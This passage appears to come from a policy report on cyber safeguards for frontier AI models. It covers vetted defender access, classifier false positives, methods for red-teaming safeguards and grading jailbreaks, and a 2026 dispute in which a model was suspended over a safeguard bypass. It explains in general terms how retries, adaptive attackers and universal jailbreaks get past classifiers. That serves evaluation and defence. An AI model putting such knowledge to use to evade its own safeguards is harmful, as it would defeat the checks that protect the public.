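It is reasonable to worry that a government could order a local company to run the model for it, and a check of the company's staff would not reveal this. But a hospital in that country faces the same criminals as hospitals elsewhere and did not choose the country's laws. Refusing the hospital access to exploit development does it little harm, but refusing it help with malware analysis during a break-in does much more, and that help would give a hostile state little that it lacks.

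Approved defenders also depend on the US government for access. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the export controls of June 2026 cut off Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A customer that had passed every check could lose access because of a decision unrelated to its conduct.

Private companies decide who counts as a defender, and some of their criteria are vague. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which seems likely to favour large and well-known organisations. OpenAI also sells tools that scan code and investigate alerts, so it may compete with some of the security companies it assesses. Anthropic reduces its discretion somewhat by accepting credentials from outside bodies. Leaving the decision entirely to others would be impractical, because the developers are best placed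 to adjust the safeguards and have to answer for the result. Giving applicants clear reasons for refusals and an independent appeal would address much of the concern about the developers' discretion.

OpenAI's individual checks show why an appeal matters. In August 2026, a technical error at OpenAI removed access from some Blue users, and the company apologised and asked them to apply again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, one of them reported being found ineligible when reapplying, after more than a month of approved use. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing Anthropic's check immediately while OpenAI kept refusing, even though Persona had confirmed the researcher's identity. Two complaints can't establish how often this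 happens. But OpenAI confirms the technical error, and according to its help page, support staff can neither override a verification decision nor explain the checks behind it.

Even people who would pass vetting may not want to apply. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's scheme as one where users accept closer surveillance in exchange for access without the usual filters. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that identity checks may lead users to move elsewhere. A researcher who handles unpublished flaws could reasonably prefer a weaker model that runs on her own machine.

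### Blocks after approval

Approval reduces blocks but doesn't end them. Anthropic warns that approved users in every tier may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told an approved customer to check the account first and then report a suspected false positive through a special form. OpenAI's approved users can also be blocked, even with Red.

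Some of these blocks result from how customers set up their access. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and a user may need to turn it on in Codex even after an administrator has enabled it. An API customer has to use the right project and, for some models, name the access tier in each request. A user with only Blue approval who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the standard safeguards even if her account is set up correctly. During an incident, she might waste an hour rewording a request when she only needed to switch to GPT-6 Sol.

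Other blocks occur because permitted work is hard to identify. A penetration tester may have approval for exploits but not for a denial-of-service attack, and the two can share many steps. The classifier still has to distinguish between them and will sometimes make mistakes.

OpenAI's 95.0 percent completion rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber is encouraging, but the test measures whether the model answers advanced requests and doesn't show whether a professional could finish a long assessment. If each step independently had a 95 percent chance of completion, an agent would get through 20 steps without a refusal only 36 percent of the time. To show how well verified access works, developers would need to publish how often safeguards block approved users in real sessions, by tier and type of work.

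## Testing the safeguards and grading reported jailbreaks

Before release, a developer needs to know how well its safeguards stop attackers and how much legitimate work they block. After release, outsiders keep finding jailbreaks, and the developer has to decide how serious each one is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

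### What a sound test needs

A test should measure how many attacks a safeguard catches and how much legitimate work it blocks at the same setting. Suppose that at a strict threshold a classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and blocks 12 percent of legitimate security work, and at a looser one it catches 60 percent and blocks 1 percent. A developer that published only the 95 percent and the 1 percent would mislead readers, because neither threshold achieves both.

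Averages over different kinds of task can also mislead. Here are invented results for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate sessions:

| Type of task | Harmful sessions caught | Legitimate sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 784 of 800 (98%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Exploits | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Scanning | 36 of 100 (36%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | 78 of 1,000 (7.8%) |

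The classifier does worse on exploits than it does overall, missing 40 percent of attackers and blocking 40 percent of professionals. The developer could raise the overall recall by adding more malware sessions to the test, without changing the classifier.

Test sessions should be as long as real ones, and testers should be able to retry blocked steps, as real attackers can until the developer bans them. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the classifier has a 30 percent chance of blocking each attempt at a step. A tester who has to stop at the first block will finish 2.8 percent of the time, while one who can try each step up to five times will finish 97.6 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent.

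Anthropic allowed such retries when it tested Fable 5. SC Media reports that the company's automated attacker attempted offensive tasks across 400 turns and could rewind when the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

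Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the 5.4 percent figure does not capture all the help an attacker may get. Anthropic explains in its system card for Fable 5 that the model therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The safeguards keep most attackers from using the stronger model's abilities, but a complete test would also count help from the weaker one.

### Why old attacks are a poor test

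The easiest test is to replay attacks that worked before, as Reflection AI did with the Iris probe. This usually overstates protection because a recorded attack can't change in response to a block. It overstates protection even more if the developer trained the new safeguard on the same attacks.

Suppose attackers know ten ways to disguise a request, all of which get past the current classifier. The developer has collected examples of six and trains a new classifier on them. The new classifier blocks 99 percent of those examples when they are replayed, but an attacker may still get through with one of the other four disguises. The developer would get a more realistic estimate by leaving two of the six out of the training data and testing on those, and a better one still by paying people to attack the new classifier. Replays remain useful for checking that an update has not made an old disguise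 work again.

Even good results against live testers can go out of date quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how this happened in the first half of the year. In January, Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a stronger attack method. By April it could find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days.

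In Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5, about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks, according to SC Media. The institute's testers needed far less time to find a jailbreak that worked in agent sessions. Hours of testing therefore mean little unless the developer also reports how skilled the testers were, what access they had and whether they could adapt their attacks.

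### Outside testers

Developers have an interest in good results, so tests by outsiders are more credible. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

The cost of finding a jailbreak is a useful measure because developers can compare it with an attacker's budget. A jailbreak that costs $20,000 to find would probably deter the hacker Fagerland watched, who spent about $5,000 in all, but a state could easily afford it. The cost per attack also falls if the finder shares or sells the method. A high cost is a good result only if the safeguards also have a low false-positive rate.

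Developers also rely on volunteers. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme doesn't cover other dangers, such as biological weapons, and Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Skilled testers therefore have little reason to spend weeks on the difficult jailbreaks that Anthropic most needs to hear about.

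Government testers have the necessary skill and can also get early access. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Access to the safeguards matters because an attacker using the public service faces them too, and a test of the model alone measures only what it can do.

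### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the model's safeguards.

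*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved to reconstruct what followed. Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

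On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, with no further details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing export controls arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Because the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

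#### How serious each side thought it was

The administration treated the bypass as a threat to national security. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by acting on the report of the bypass.

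Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It argued that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

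Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was one of the few outsiders to read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Moussouris and other security professionals then signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and have the analysis behind them re-examined. Her assessment of the report is probably the best independent one available, although Anthropic gave her the report.

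The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had damaged its relations with security officials by adding about 50 organisations to a list of approved Mythos users. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require for such letters.

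#### The return, and what only Anthropic reports

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

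Several independent reports confirm the dates, the order and the suspension. But the main evidence that the bypass was harmless comes only from Anthropic, which tested whether weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Moussouris's opinion supports Anthropic's conclusion, but she did not publish her own comparison.

The figure of over 99 percent also comes from Anthropic, which trained a classifier to recognise one technique and then measured how well it recognised that technique. Like any replay test, this is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle the next technique. The reported rise in false positives is more credible because Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate it, but the company did not say how large the rise was.

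Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". When a member of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. If both accounts are accurate, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. The restriction could still be consistent with that rating, since strong safeguards may not be enough for a model that officials consider dangerous if misused.

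### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way of measuring a jailbreak's severity. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
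| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models an attack still takes | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

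The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors can raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. They need this option because the formula simply adds the scores. A secret, hard-to-use jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, but it would be much more urgent if it exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic gives that case as a reason to raise the level, along with jailbreaks that it can't fix soon and jailbreaks that become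 more dangerous when combined with other findings.

A jailbreak's level depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have scored for capability gain in December 2021, but would be level 0 now that every scanner detects it.

#### Would it have settled the dispute?

According to Anthropic, its tests showed no capability gain from the Amazon bypass, which would make it level 0. Officials who believed it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher on that axis. The scale would have narrowed the disagreement to whether attackers could get the same results elsewhere, but would not have resolved it.

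Anthropic's tests only partly answer this question, because the company did not report how often the weaker models succeeded. An assessor would need those success rates before giving a score of zero, especially since a zero ends the scoring. It would also help if the assessor were not the company that might have to withdraw its product from the market.

CNAS proposed such a process while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants and test them on other companies' models. They would then match the response to the risk, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. Testing other companies' models would give the government its own evidence on capability gain.

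CNAS also suggested four axes, which only partly match Anthropic's. Universality resembles breadth, and diffusion covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. "Unlocks" rates the danger of what the model provides, with a low rating for abilities that are already available. The fourth axis, depth, separates jailbreaks that work for one reply from those that last through a conversation or a long agent task. This matters for coding agents because an attacker may need the safeguards to fail for hours. Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, but Anthropic could add it to its scale or count it under ease of weaponisation.

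The security industry has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of its use. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The overlap with Anthropic's axes suggests that the industry is moving towards a common approach.

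A shared scale would also make developers' statements easier to interpret. In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same there as in the draft, the statement covers only level 4. A level 3 jailbreak would still be serious, so customers would learn more from a count of confirmed jailbreaks at each level.

### The November 2026 release pause

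In June the government decided that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic disagreed. In November, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the safeguards for its unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of someone using an AI model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

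Some coverage combined this pause with a separate decision that Amodei announced in the same essay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The release pause applies to models Anthropic has already trained, and it ends when the classifiers are good enough rather than on a fixed date.

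Anthropic could have released the models with a wider safety margin, as it did with Fable 5. That would have blocked even more legitimate security work, and a wide margin may not stop an expert who finds a new kind of jailbreak. A pause avoids both problems but delays the models' benefits for everyone else. Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic could still give approved defenders a new model and time to find and fix flaws before the public got access.

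The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost when it judges its safeguards too weak. It is less informative about the safeguards themselves, because Amodei did not give the classifiers' recall or false-positive rate, or define the standard they failed to meet. He was also arguing for laws that would let a government body require such pauses, so the announcement also served a political purpose.

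Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this, because Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its own employees have. Before the pause ends, they could test whether the improved classifiers are ready, but the public would need to know the required recall and false-positive rate to judge the result.
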